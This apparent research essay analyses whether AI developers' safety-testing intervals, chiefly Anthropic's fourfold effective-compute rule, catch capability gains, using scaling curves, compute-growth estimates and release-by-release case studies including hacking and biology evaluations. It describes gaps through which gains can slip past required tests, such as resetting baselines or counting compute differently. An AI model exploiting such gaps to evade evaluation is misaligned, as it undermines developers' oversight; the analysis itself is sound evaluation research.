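Success rates usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. A weak model fails nearly every time, a strong one succeeds nearly every time, and the rate changes fastest in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

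score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores rise steeply with capability if the tasks are about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much capability comes from compute alone. They compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share training methods and data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. A fourfold step therefore adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units, and a sixfold step adds 0.30. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, which is equivalent to four and a half fourfold steps.

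The table shows how a gain of 0.23 units changes a model's success rate. The benchmark the paper used to set its scale has a slope of 1. The slopes of 5 and 10 are assumptions that show how the result changes on steeper benchmarks.

| Success rate before the step | After, slope 1 | After, slope 5 | After, slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% | 76% | 91% |
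| 95% | 96% | 98% | 99.5% |

Near the bottom of the curve, a full fourfold step can barely change a model's score. On the test with slope 5, the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, a difference that could easily go undetected on a small test. The next two steps raise it to about 9% and then 25%. Near the top, the score hardly moves because the test is nearly saturated, although the model's failure rate falls by two-thirds. A developer can measure a fourfold step clearly only on tests where its models score somewhere in the middle.

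Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, which made the tests more sensitive at low success rates. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of passing such a task. After one fourfold step, that chance rises to 27% on the slope-5 test and 63% on the slope-10 test. So even with this rule, a single step on a steep test can take a model from probably failing a task to probably passing it.

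### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Researchers disagree about whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow or only seem to because of how people score them. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities can jump while loss improves gradually, but add that some jumps may be only apparent, for example when a test counts only exactly right answers and gives no credit for getting closer. They also cite tasks on which larger models did worse, though further scaling reversed this trend in some cases.

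Suppose an attack has ten stages that must all succeed, and a model succeeds at each stage half the time. If each stage behaves like the slope-5 test, three successive fourfold steps raise the success rate per stage from 50% to 76%, 91% and 97%. The chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 7%, 39% and 74%. A tester who records only complete attacks sees almost no successes and then a large jump, and misses the steady progress that scoring each stage would show from the start.

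The leap is still real for safety purposes, because the attacker needs all ten stages. Scoring each stage gives earlier warning, but only if the testers picked the right stages. Heim and Koessler call identifying a suitable continuous measure "itself a complex problem". In 2024 they also considered capability forecasts highly unreliable, citing how much forecasters disagreed.

More recent work has had some success in predicting the performance of AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks on their own. It measures performance by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between a general capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both measures and keeping the rest to check the fit. The capability score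 accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 62%, and two of them, including a well-known coding test, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all.

By this formula, the gain from fourfold compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.4, and the gain from sixfold compute multiplies it by about 3. The fourfold figure ranges from 1.8 to 2.8 across the three Llama families. These figures are extrapolations, because the Llama models are older and weaker than the agents the formula applies to.

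A general score can also hide strength in one field. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A developer that relied on the overall score could therefore be wrong by several points about a model's progress in software engineering, which is closer to hacking than mathematics is.

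### How long a step takes

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a step of size I takes 12 × ln I / ln G months. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic described a hypothetical baseline year in which a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so G is nine. At that rate, a fourfold step takes 7.6 months and a sixfold step takes 9.8 months. In the same footnote, Anthropic said it would count an 81-fold gain in a year as progress at double the normal rate. A fourfold step would then take 3.8 months.

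Anthropic presented these figures as an example, and published estimates of both factors are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, vary far more:

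- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) are close to threefold or fourfold, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- Ho and colleagues arrive at sixfold, with a range from no progress at all to 50-fold.
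- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates from February 2026, offers a best guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold.

The last estimate measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing level of ability with less compute. The table omits it because, although it matters for the spread of dangerous models, it is a poor guide to how fast the most capable models advance. Each row except Anthropic's example combines fivefold compute growth with one of the other estimates.

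| Source of the efficiency figure | Compute × efficiency | Growth a year | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example (assumed) | 3 × 3 | 9 | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| Gundlach (estimated) | 5 × 1.6 | 8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Older estimates | 5 × 3 | 15 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (estimated) | 5 × 6 | 30 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
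| Epoch AI's survey (best guess) | 5 × 10 | 50 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the time a fourfold step takes much more than uncertainty about compute growth does. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, raising compute growth from fourfold to sixfold a year shortens that time only from 5.2 months to 4.6. If compute grows fivefold a year, the 80% interval for algorithmic progress from Epoch AI's survey implies a range of 3.0 to 7.2 months.

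Multiplying the two factors also ignores that some methods help more at larger scales. Using experiments on small models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a hundredfold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, and it attributes much of the rest to methods that help more as models grow. In experiments described in Epoch AI's survey, replacing an older network design with the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works this way, a developer that stops adding compute will also see slower gains in efficiency.

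The fivefold growth in compute may not describe recent models either. It is a trend over six years, and according to the February 2026 survey, capabilities had improved over the past year "without much training compute growth". If compute stayed flat and efficiency rose tenfold a year, a fourfold step would take 7.2 months. But spending has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those sums also pay for experiments and for running models for customers, so they don't show how fast individual training runs are growing.

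The growth rate also determines how long the safety buffer lasts. The 1.5-fold margin that Anthropic's original scheme left in the worst case lasts 2.2 months at ninefold annual growth. At 50-fold it lasts 1.2 months, barely more than the month Anthropic allowed for testing and deciding. These figures are averages over a company's whole development effort, so a training run already under way may use up the margin faster or more slowly.

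### What a step adds on outside measures

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the September 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculated this rate by fitting a straight line through 13 models that each had the best score at release. METR has published several growth rates for the time horizon. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for those released since 2024.

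Both rates come from tests of actual models. Converting them into gains per step also requires the growth rate of effective compute, which nobody outside the companies can measure directly. The table reuses the growth rates from the previous one.

| Assumed growth a year | Index points, fourfold step | Index points, sixfold step | Horizon doublings per fourfold step, at 131 days | Horizon doublings per fourfold step, at 89 days |
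|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 8.8 | 11.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 15-fold | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 30-fold | 5.7 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50-fold | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The slower effective compute grows, the more capability each fourfold step adds. The index rises by 14 points a year whatever the growth rate, so having fewer steps in a year means a larger gain in each. Anthropic's ninefold example therefore implies that the index can rise by nearly nine points between two tests.

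The Llama models provide a check that does not depend on any estimate of algorithmic progress. The index uses Ho and colleagues' method but different units. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. A fourfold increase in compute with no change in training method then adds about 5.5 points.

Epoch AI's scores for individual Llama models suggest a wider range. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 15 points higher, or about nine points per fourfold step. The largest Llama 3.1 model is about fifty times the size of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or about five points per step. At 14 points a year, the leading models would gain the equivalent of one fourfold step every four to eight months.

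Anthropic's 2024–25 definition required much the same calculation, but for pretrained models. The index scores finished products, which include the gains from post-training. If post-training produced much of the recent progress, a developer that counts only pretraining will reach its fourfold mark later, after a larger total capability gain.

Progress was slower when Anthropic chose its interval in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by six points a year. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 points took 11 months, compared with less than five months at the later rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. A rule that required tests after a fixed gain in capability would have required them about twice as often after the acceleration. A rule based on pretraining compute alone would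 have required more frequent tests only if pretraining compute had also started growing faster.

Anthropic's first warning test uses two-to-eight-hour tasks, and going from two hours to eight is two doublings of the horizon. At ninefold growth, one fourfold step adds 1.8 to 2.6 doublings, enough to take a model from an even chance of completing the shortest of these tasks to roughly an even chance of completing the longest. At 30-fold growth, a step adds 1.1 to 1.7 doublings, so the same change takes between one and two steps. The horizon figures come from METR's tasks, which are different and mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the comparison shows only the rough size of a step.

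A single step is hard to detect on either measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. That range spans more than two doublings, which exceeds the gain from one fourfold step on most of these assumptions. On the index, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is also wider than the 5.5-point gain. Testers who compare two models on the same tasks can detect smaller differences than these intervals suggest, because some errors affect both models alike.

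Time-horizon estimates have become even less precise for the strongest models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the task set as nearly saturated, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The doubling rates therefore describe the period up to early 2026 better than the period after it.

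### Several releases within one step

Companies now release models much more often than every four to eight months. If a developer releases three models a quarter and its effective compute grows 30-fold a year, each release adds a factor of 1.33, and the total increase passes fourfold at the fifth release. At ninefold annual growth, each release adds a factor of 1.2, and the total passes fourfold at the eighth.

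Record scores on the index follow the same pattern across the industry. From OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by almost 26 points in 12 increments. Eleven of these were smaller than 3.2 points, and the largest was 6.0. If a fourfold step adds 5.5 points, only the largest increment exceeded one step, but the total rise was equivalent to nearly five steps.

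A developer's choice of earlier model for comparison therefore matters. The scores below, from five successive OpenAI models, only illustrate the arithmetic, because OpenAI's policy no longer set an interval in effective compute.

| Model | Release | Index score | Gain on the previous model | Gain since GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
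| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |

Suppose a company had fully tested GPT-5.2 and planned to test again after a gain of 5.5 points. If it compared each model only with the one before, it would never have tested again, because no single gain exceeded 2.9 points. If it measured every gain from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 would have fallen just short of the threshold and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed it. If a step were worth nine points instead, even GPT-5.6 Sol would not have needed new tests.

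Anthropic avoided the mistake in its 2024–25 wording by using the last fully tested model as the baseline, but the rule works only if the company follows it. If it gives a new release a few quick tests and then uses that release as the baseline, the count restarts, and a series of small gains can take a model past a threshold without triggering a full round of tests.

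## Releases that fell inside one interval

Anthropic released several models that it judged to have less than four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully tested. Outsiders can compare those judgements with the models' published scores. The best-known dispute is about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* compares the new model with Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model until then. The largest gain was on a private coding test, which Anthropic built from bug fixes and new features that programmers had submitted to open-source projects. The model received a description of the change, then searched and edited the project's files, typically three or four and sometimes as many as twenty. It could run its code and correct mistakes, but had no internet access. A solution counted only if it passed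 all the project's tests, which the model couldn't see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%.

Anthropic nevertheless said that the new model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" at which it would run its full set of tests. It did not say how much effective compute had grown or mention the policy's three-month rule.

The company still tested the model for dangerous capabilities, partly because it had promised governments it would do so before major releases. It also wrote that it had a lot to learn about how often to test. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it used automated knowledge tests and measured how much the model helped non-experts. For hacking, it tested whether the model could find and exploit flaws in practice systems. For autonomy, it tested whether the model could write professional-quality code,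 using tasks similar to those in the private coding test.

Anthropic set numerical warning levels in each field. If the model had exceeded them, a council of company staff and outside experts would have decided whether to test further or strengthen the protections. The company reported that the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus in the risky fields but did not exceed the warning levels. It gave no scores, so readers can't tell how close the model came to them.

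The tests may also have understated what the model could do. Safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers anyway, and it acknowledged that the answers might still be too guarded. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR made an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, infers that the institute probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic didn't mention anything deeper. Access matters because testers who can't get past a model's refusals may miss abilities that users later find. Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

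### Whether the jump showed that fourfold was too large

In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that a fourfold threshold might be too large if a model could nearly double its score on the coding test without reaching it. The commenter considered the test an unusually valid measure of the skills a model would need to survive and spread without human help, and thought a jump this large should probably require a full round of tests. "Nearly double" is a slight exaggeration, since the score rose from 38% to 64%, a factor of 1.7.

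Ho and colleagues fitted S-curves to benchmark scores. By their formula, a fourfold increase in effective compute raises a success rate of 38% to 44% on a test with a slope of 1, to 66% with a slope of 5 and to 86% with a slope of 10. A score of 64% is therefore consistent with slightly less than fourfold growth if the test's slope is about 5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the slope. If it was much lower, either effective compute had grown more than fourfold or the company had improved the model's coding in ways not included in its estimate of effective compute.

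The commenter's complaint has force even if Anthropic's estimate was right, because the policy required no new tests after a jump this large.

The commenter also proposed that Anthropic use its main measure of scale to predict a new model's scores on dangerous-capability tests. If the model beat any prediction by 10% or more, Anthropic would reconsider both its forecasting method and the fourfold threshold. Outsiders did not know whether the company had expected a score near 64%. If it had, the people who chose the threshold may have been willing to accept jumps of that size.

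A 10% limit would cause some false alarms. On a test with 100 problems, a score near 64% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Suppose a company makes perfect forecasts for ten independent tests of this kind. If the limit means ten percentage points, there is about a 17% chance that at least one score will beat its forecast by more than the limit. If it means a tenth of the predicted score, the chance is about 62%. False alarms would matter little if they only led to a review of the forecasts, but they would be expensive if each one required a full round of tests.

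### Coding skill as a measure of danger

The commenter reasonably treated coding as relevant, since Anthropic used similar tasks to test for dangerous autonomy and had included programming in its 2023 warning test. But repairing open-source software requires no knowledge of biology, and a model that can do it may still be unable to obtain money or avoid detection.

The private test also showed an unusually large gain. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose 2.9-fold on that test. The odds rose 1.8-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that also uses real software problems, and 1.4-fold on graduate-level science questions. Some of the difference may come from how steeply each test's scores rise with capability.

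In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and said that neither had triggered the full set of tests. The scores below come from the *Model Card Addendum* for the two releases.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private coding test | 38% | 64% | 78% | 74% |
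| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.7% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 80.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku solved almost twice as many coding problems as Claude 3 Opus but did worse on science and general knowledge. No single figure for effective compute can describe both results. With a slope of 5, the coding score would imply that Haiku had about six times the effective compute of Opus, while the science score would imply that it had less.

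This makes a single coding score weaker evidence of a model's general ability, and even weaker evidence of its ability to help with biological weapons. Relying on a general measure is also risky for a developer, because a skill close to one of the developer's thresholds can improve greatly while the general measure falls. The Haiku scores support OpenAI's decision to track each kind of risk separately.

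The first Sonnet release and its upgrade together raised the private coding score from 38% to 78%. The whole rise fits inside one interval, with less than fourfold growth in effective compute, only if the test has a slope of at least 7.5. With a slope of 5, it corresponds to about eightfold growth. Anthropic did not name the earlier model it compared the upgrade with. It gave April 2024 as the knowledge cut-off for both versions, which suggests that much of the second gain came from post-training.

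The upgraded model could also operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard commands. It completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of this skill, compared with 72% for people. Anthropic reviewed whether the new ability changed the risks and decided that its existing tests were adequate. It again found stronger performance in all three dangerous fields, but nothing that required level 3 protections.

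### Growth hidden by a smaller model

Another commenter thought the main problem was how to count effective compute for a model trained on an unusually large amount of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a fixed number of operations, a developer gets roughly the best performance with 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers instead train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less to use than Claude 3 Opus, so the commenter suspected that Anthropic had done this.

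The commenter's example starts with a model that has N parameters. The developer next trains a model with N/3 parameters on nine times as much text, then one with 3N parameters on three times as much text as the original. Each new model uses three times the training compute of the one before, which is less than a fourfold increase. But the small model performs about as well as the original, so almost all of the gain from the ninefold increase in compute comes with the large model.

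The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to past training runs supports the example. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for a starting model with 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Compared with the start | Reducible loss | Effective compute judged by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | N | 20N | 120N² | 1 | 0.156 | 1 |
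| Small model | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | 3 | 0.152 | 1.1 |
| Large model | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | 9 | 0.105 | 9 |

A participant replied that the example counted compute rather than effective compute. Effective compute is supposed to account for better choices of model size and data, so the first two models should have the same effective compute because they perform equally well.

The commenter accepted this as a reasonable definition but doubted it was the usual one. Researchers often compare two network designs by training each as efficiently as possible and measuring how much compute one saves. An improved version of the Transformer, for example, needs about a fifth of the original's compute to predict text equally well. A developer can then calculate the effective compute of any model with the improved design by multiplying its training compute by five, even for a model trained on far more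 text than is efficient. Since all three models in the example use the same design, their effective compute under this method would be 1, 3 and 9.

The choice of method can let a model exceed the safety buffer untested. Suppose a developer fully tests the small model and then uses it as the baseline. By multiplication, the large model is only threefold above the baseline and needs no new tests. Judged by loss, it is about eightfold above, which exceeds Anthropic's sixfold buffer. A small model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore have a dangerous successor before another test was due. If the developer kept the starting model as its baseline, the large model would be ninefold above it by either method and would be tested.

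However, the example does not explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding score. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the small model in such a sequence, it should have performed about as well as Claude 3 Opus, but it did much better. Multiplication would also have made its effective compute look larger. The risk of missing a large step would have come with the next big model.

Nobody in the discussion knew which method Anthropic had used. Its 2023 policy allowed either, because the definition suggests multiplication while the proposal to track prediction loss suggests comparing performance. The later definition resolved the ambiguity for the releases that followed it, but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under that definition, a small model trained on extra text would count as a step only if it did better on the tests related to the risks.

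### Later releases below the threshold

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, fits its classification much better. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), it did not have four times the effective compute of Claude Opus 4 or six more months of post-training improvements. Anthropic was therefore not required to run new tests, but it ran automated ones voluntarily. Opus 4.1 solved an average of 18.4 of 42 difficult software problems, up from 16.6 for Opus 4. Even if that test had a slope of only 1, the gain would correspond to less than threefold growth in effective compute.

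The other results changed little. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4. The newer model scored slightly higher on one long virology task, slightly lower on another, and worse on several AI research tasks. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and arranged no new government tests before release, reserving that expensive work for larger upgrades.

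Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September 2025 and is harder to classify from outside. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the model was not "notably more capable" under the policy, but that it outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests. It also reports "meaningful improvements in cyber capabilities", especially in discovering vulnerabilities, and better results on several biology tests. These findings are compatible because the policy measured effective compute on a weighted set of tests, where small gains in other fields can offset a large gain in one.

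Anthropic tested several versions of Sonnet 4.5 during training and judged its capabilities by the highest score among them. It released the model with level 3 protections and judged it well below level 4 in every field. These tests were voluntary and partly made up for what the fourfold rule did not cover.

How large a gain Claude Sonnet 4.6 made in February 2026 depends on which model it is compared with. It scored 58.3% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 13.6% for Sonnet 4.5, a large jump for customers who used the Sonnet models. But Anthropic had just released the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 68.8%. In its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the baseline and concluded that the new model was not notably more capable than Opus 4.6, which its safety testers had already examined.

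| Release below the threshold | Earlier model | Software result, earlier → new | Biology result, earlier → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 38% → 64%, private test | Higher, no scores published |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 40% → 44%, hard problems | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Higher | 0.48 → 0.51 |
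| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% → 79.6%, SWE-bench Verified | 0.60 → 0.59 |

The numerical biology scores come from questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Each of the three later releases scored close to the adjacent model, but the score rose from 0.47 for Opus 4 to 0.59 for Sonnet 4.6 in nine months. Anthropic warned that gradual changes on this kind of test can hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold.

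Sonnet 4.6 was also close to some of the company's limits, although it was not a large advance in capability. It solved an average of 21.7 out of 45 hard software problems, just below the warning level of 22.5 and slightly more than Opus 4.6. It also solved every challenge in a set of hacking tests at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic said its hacking tests were too close to saturated to track progress, so the two models' similar scores on them are weak evidence that Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6.

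By mid-2026, Anthropic was asking whether a new model advanced the limit of what its models could do. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not. In June, Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5, which did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Comparing a new model with a stronger one requires no estimate of effective compute, provided that the company has thoroughly tested the stronger model. However, this method cannot measure the size of the step when the new model is the strongest yet.

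## Gains from reasoning training and from longer thinking

Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose effective compute as their measure when most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reasoning training, a later stage that at first used little compute, and from letting models think longer on each task.

### Why prediction loss misses both

Reasoning models begin as ordinary language models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains that after pretraining on human-written text, they go through reinforcement learning, in which they get feedback on their solutions to difficult problems. Developers prefer problems that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.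 In the process, it learns to reason at length, notice mistakes and try other approaches.

Reinforcement learning rewards a correct solution regardless of its wording, so a model can become much better at solving problems while its prediction loss on human-written text stays the same or rises.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. Users can increase it by allowing longer reasoning, more tool use or several attempts. None of this changes the weights, so the model's prediction loss stays the same however long it works.

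Total training compute does little to explain the gains of early reasoning models, because reasoning training was a small part of it. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported in 2025 that reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 model cost about $1 million. Leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining. If reasoning training grows tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%.

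That changes as the reasoning stage grows. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase in reasoning compute raises the total 5.5-fold, enough to trigger a fourfold rule that counts both stages. Such a rule was therefore least useful when reasoning training was new and used little compute.

### GPT-4.5 compared with o1 and o3

OpenAI made GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, by pretraining a much larger model. It made its first reasoning models, o1 (December 2024) and o3 (April 2025), mainly by adding new training to existing models.

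Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip achieved 40% of its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* imply about 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so training compute grew roughly 12-fold to 57-fold. Even if GPT-4 used twice that much, the increase was at least sixfold. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) also reported improving on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than tenfold. If that refers to better methods, effective compute grew much more than training compute.

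By contrast, o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on science and mathematics tests without a large increase in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

The table compares the models on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. In the hacking challenges, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, and it passes if it succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. In the biology tests, it has to find out what went wrong in laboratory work. The scores come from OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the GPT-4.5 card and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. GPT-4o's scores are calculated from the gains OpenAI reported for other models over GPT-4o.

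| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, high-school level | – | 53% | 46% | 89% |
| Hacking, university level | – | 16% | 13% | 68% |
| Hacking, professional level | – | 2% | 13% | 59% |
| Virology, multiple choice | 41% | 56% | 59% | Above 40% |
| Laboratory protocols, short answers (ProtocolQA) | About 16% | 18% | 24% | – |
| Laboratory protocols, short answers (BioLP-Bench) | 20% | 29% | 33–34% | – |

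The larger pretraining run added almost as much as reasoning training in virology (15 points compared with 18), but less on both protocol tests. In hacking, GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1 on the two easier levels and much worse on the professional level. o3 solved more than four times as many professional challenges as o1.

The S-curve formula used earlier converts a rise from 13% to 59% into about two fourfold steps, assuming the test has a slope of 5. The conversion is rough because the formula was not designed for success within 12 attempts and nobody outside OpenAI knows the test's slope.

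A rule that required new tests after each fourfold increase, counting only training compute, would have covered GPT-4.5 but probably not o3. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the same risk ratings as o1 in all four categories it tracked. In practice, OpenAI tested all these models, and its policy at the time of o1 and GPT-4.5 also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The comparison also understates GPT-4.5's advance, because its compute is measured against GPT-4, from 2023, but its test scores against the newer GPT-4o.

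The increase in hacking skill was also limited. When OpenAI tested o3 on a simulated online shop's network, the model never succeeded without being given partly written attack code. In tests by the security company Pattern Labs, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges and 7 of 13 medium ones, but none of the four hard ones. OpenAI attributed o3's better scores on the company's own hacking challenges to improved tool use and an ability to make use of long attempts, so part of the gain came from test-time compute.

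The successors to these models combine the two approaches in ways that are harder to separate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. That estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

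### How larger budgets change the results

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much a model's scores depend on test-time compute. It ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, dating from May 2025 to March 2026.

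They also used AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Ten models had attempted a set of 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without. When an attempt outgrew the model's context window, the model replaced the earlier parts with its own summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers. The researchers chose simple methods, so the results are a lower bound on what extra compute can achieve.

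| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

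The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The software tests already had generous limits, so their small gains don't show that test-time compute is unimportant for software. HealthBench's limit, by contrast, rose more than 600-fold, and its scores still hardly changed.

All ten models' hacking scores were still rising when they reached 50 million tokens. AISI's article about the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking challenges only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

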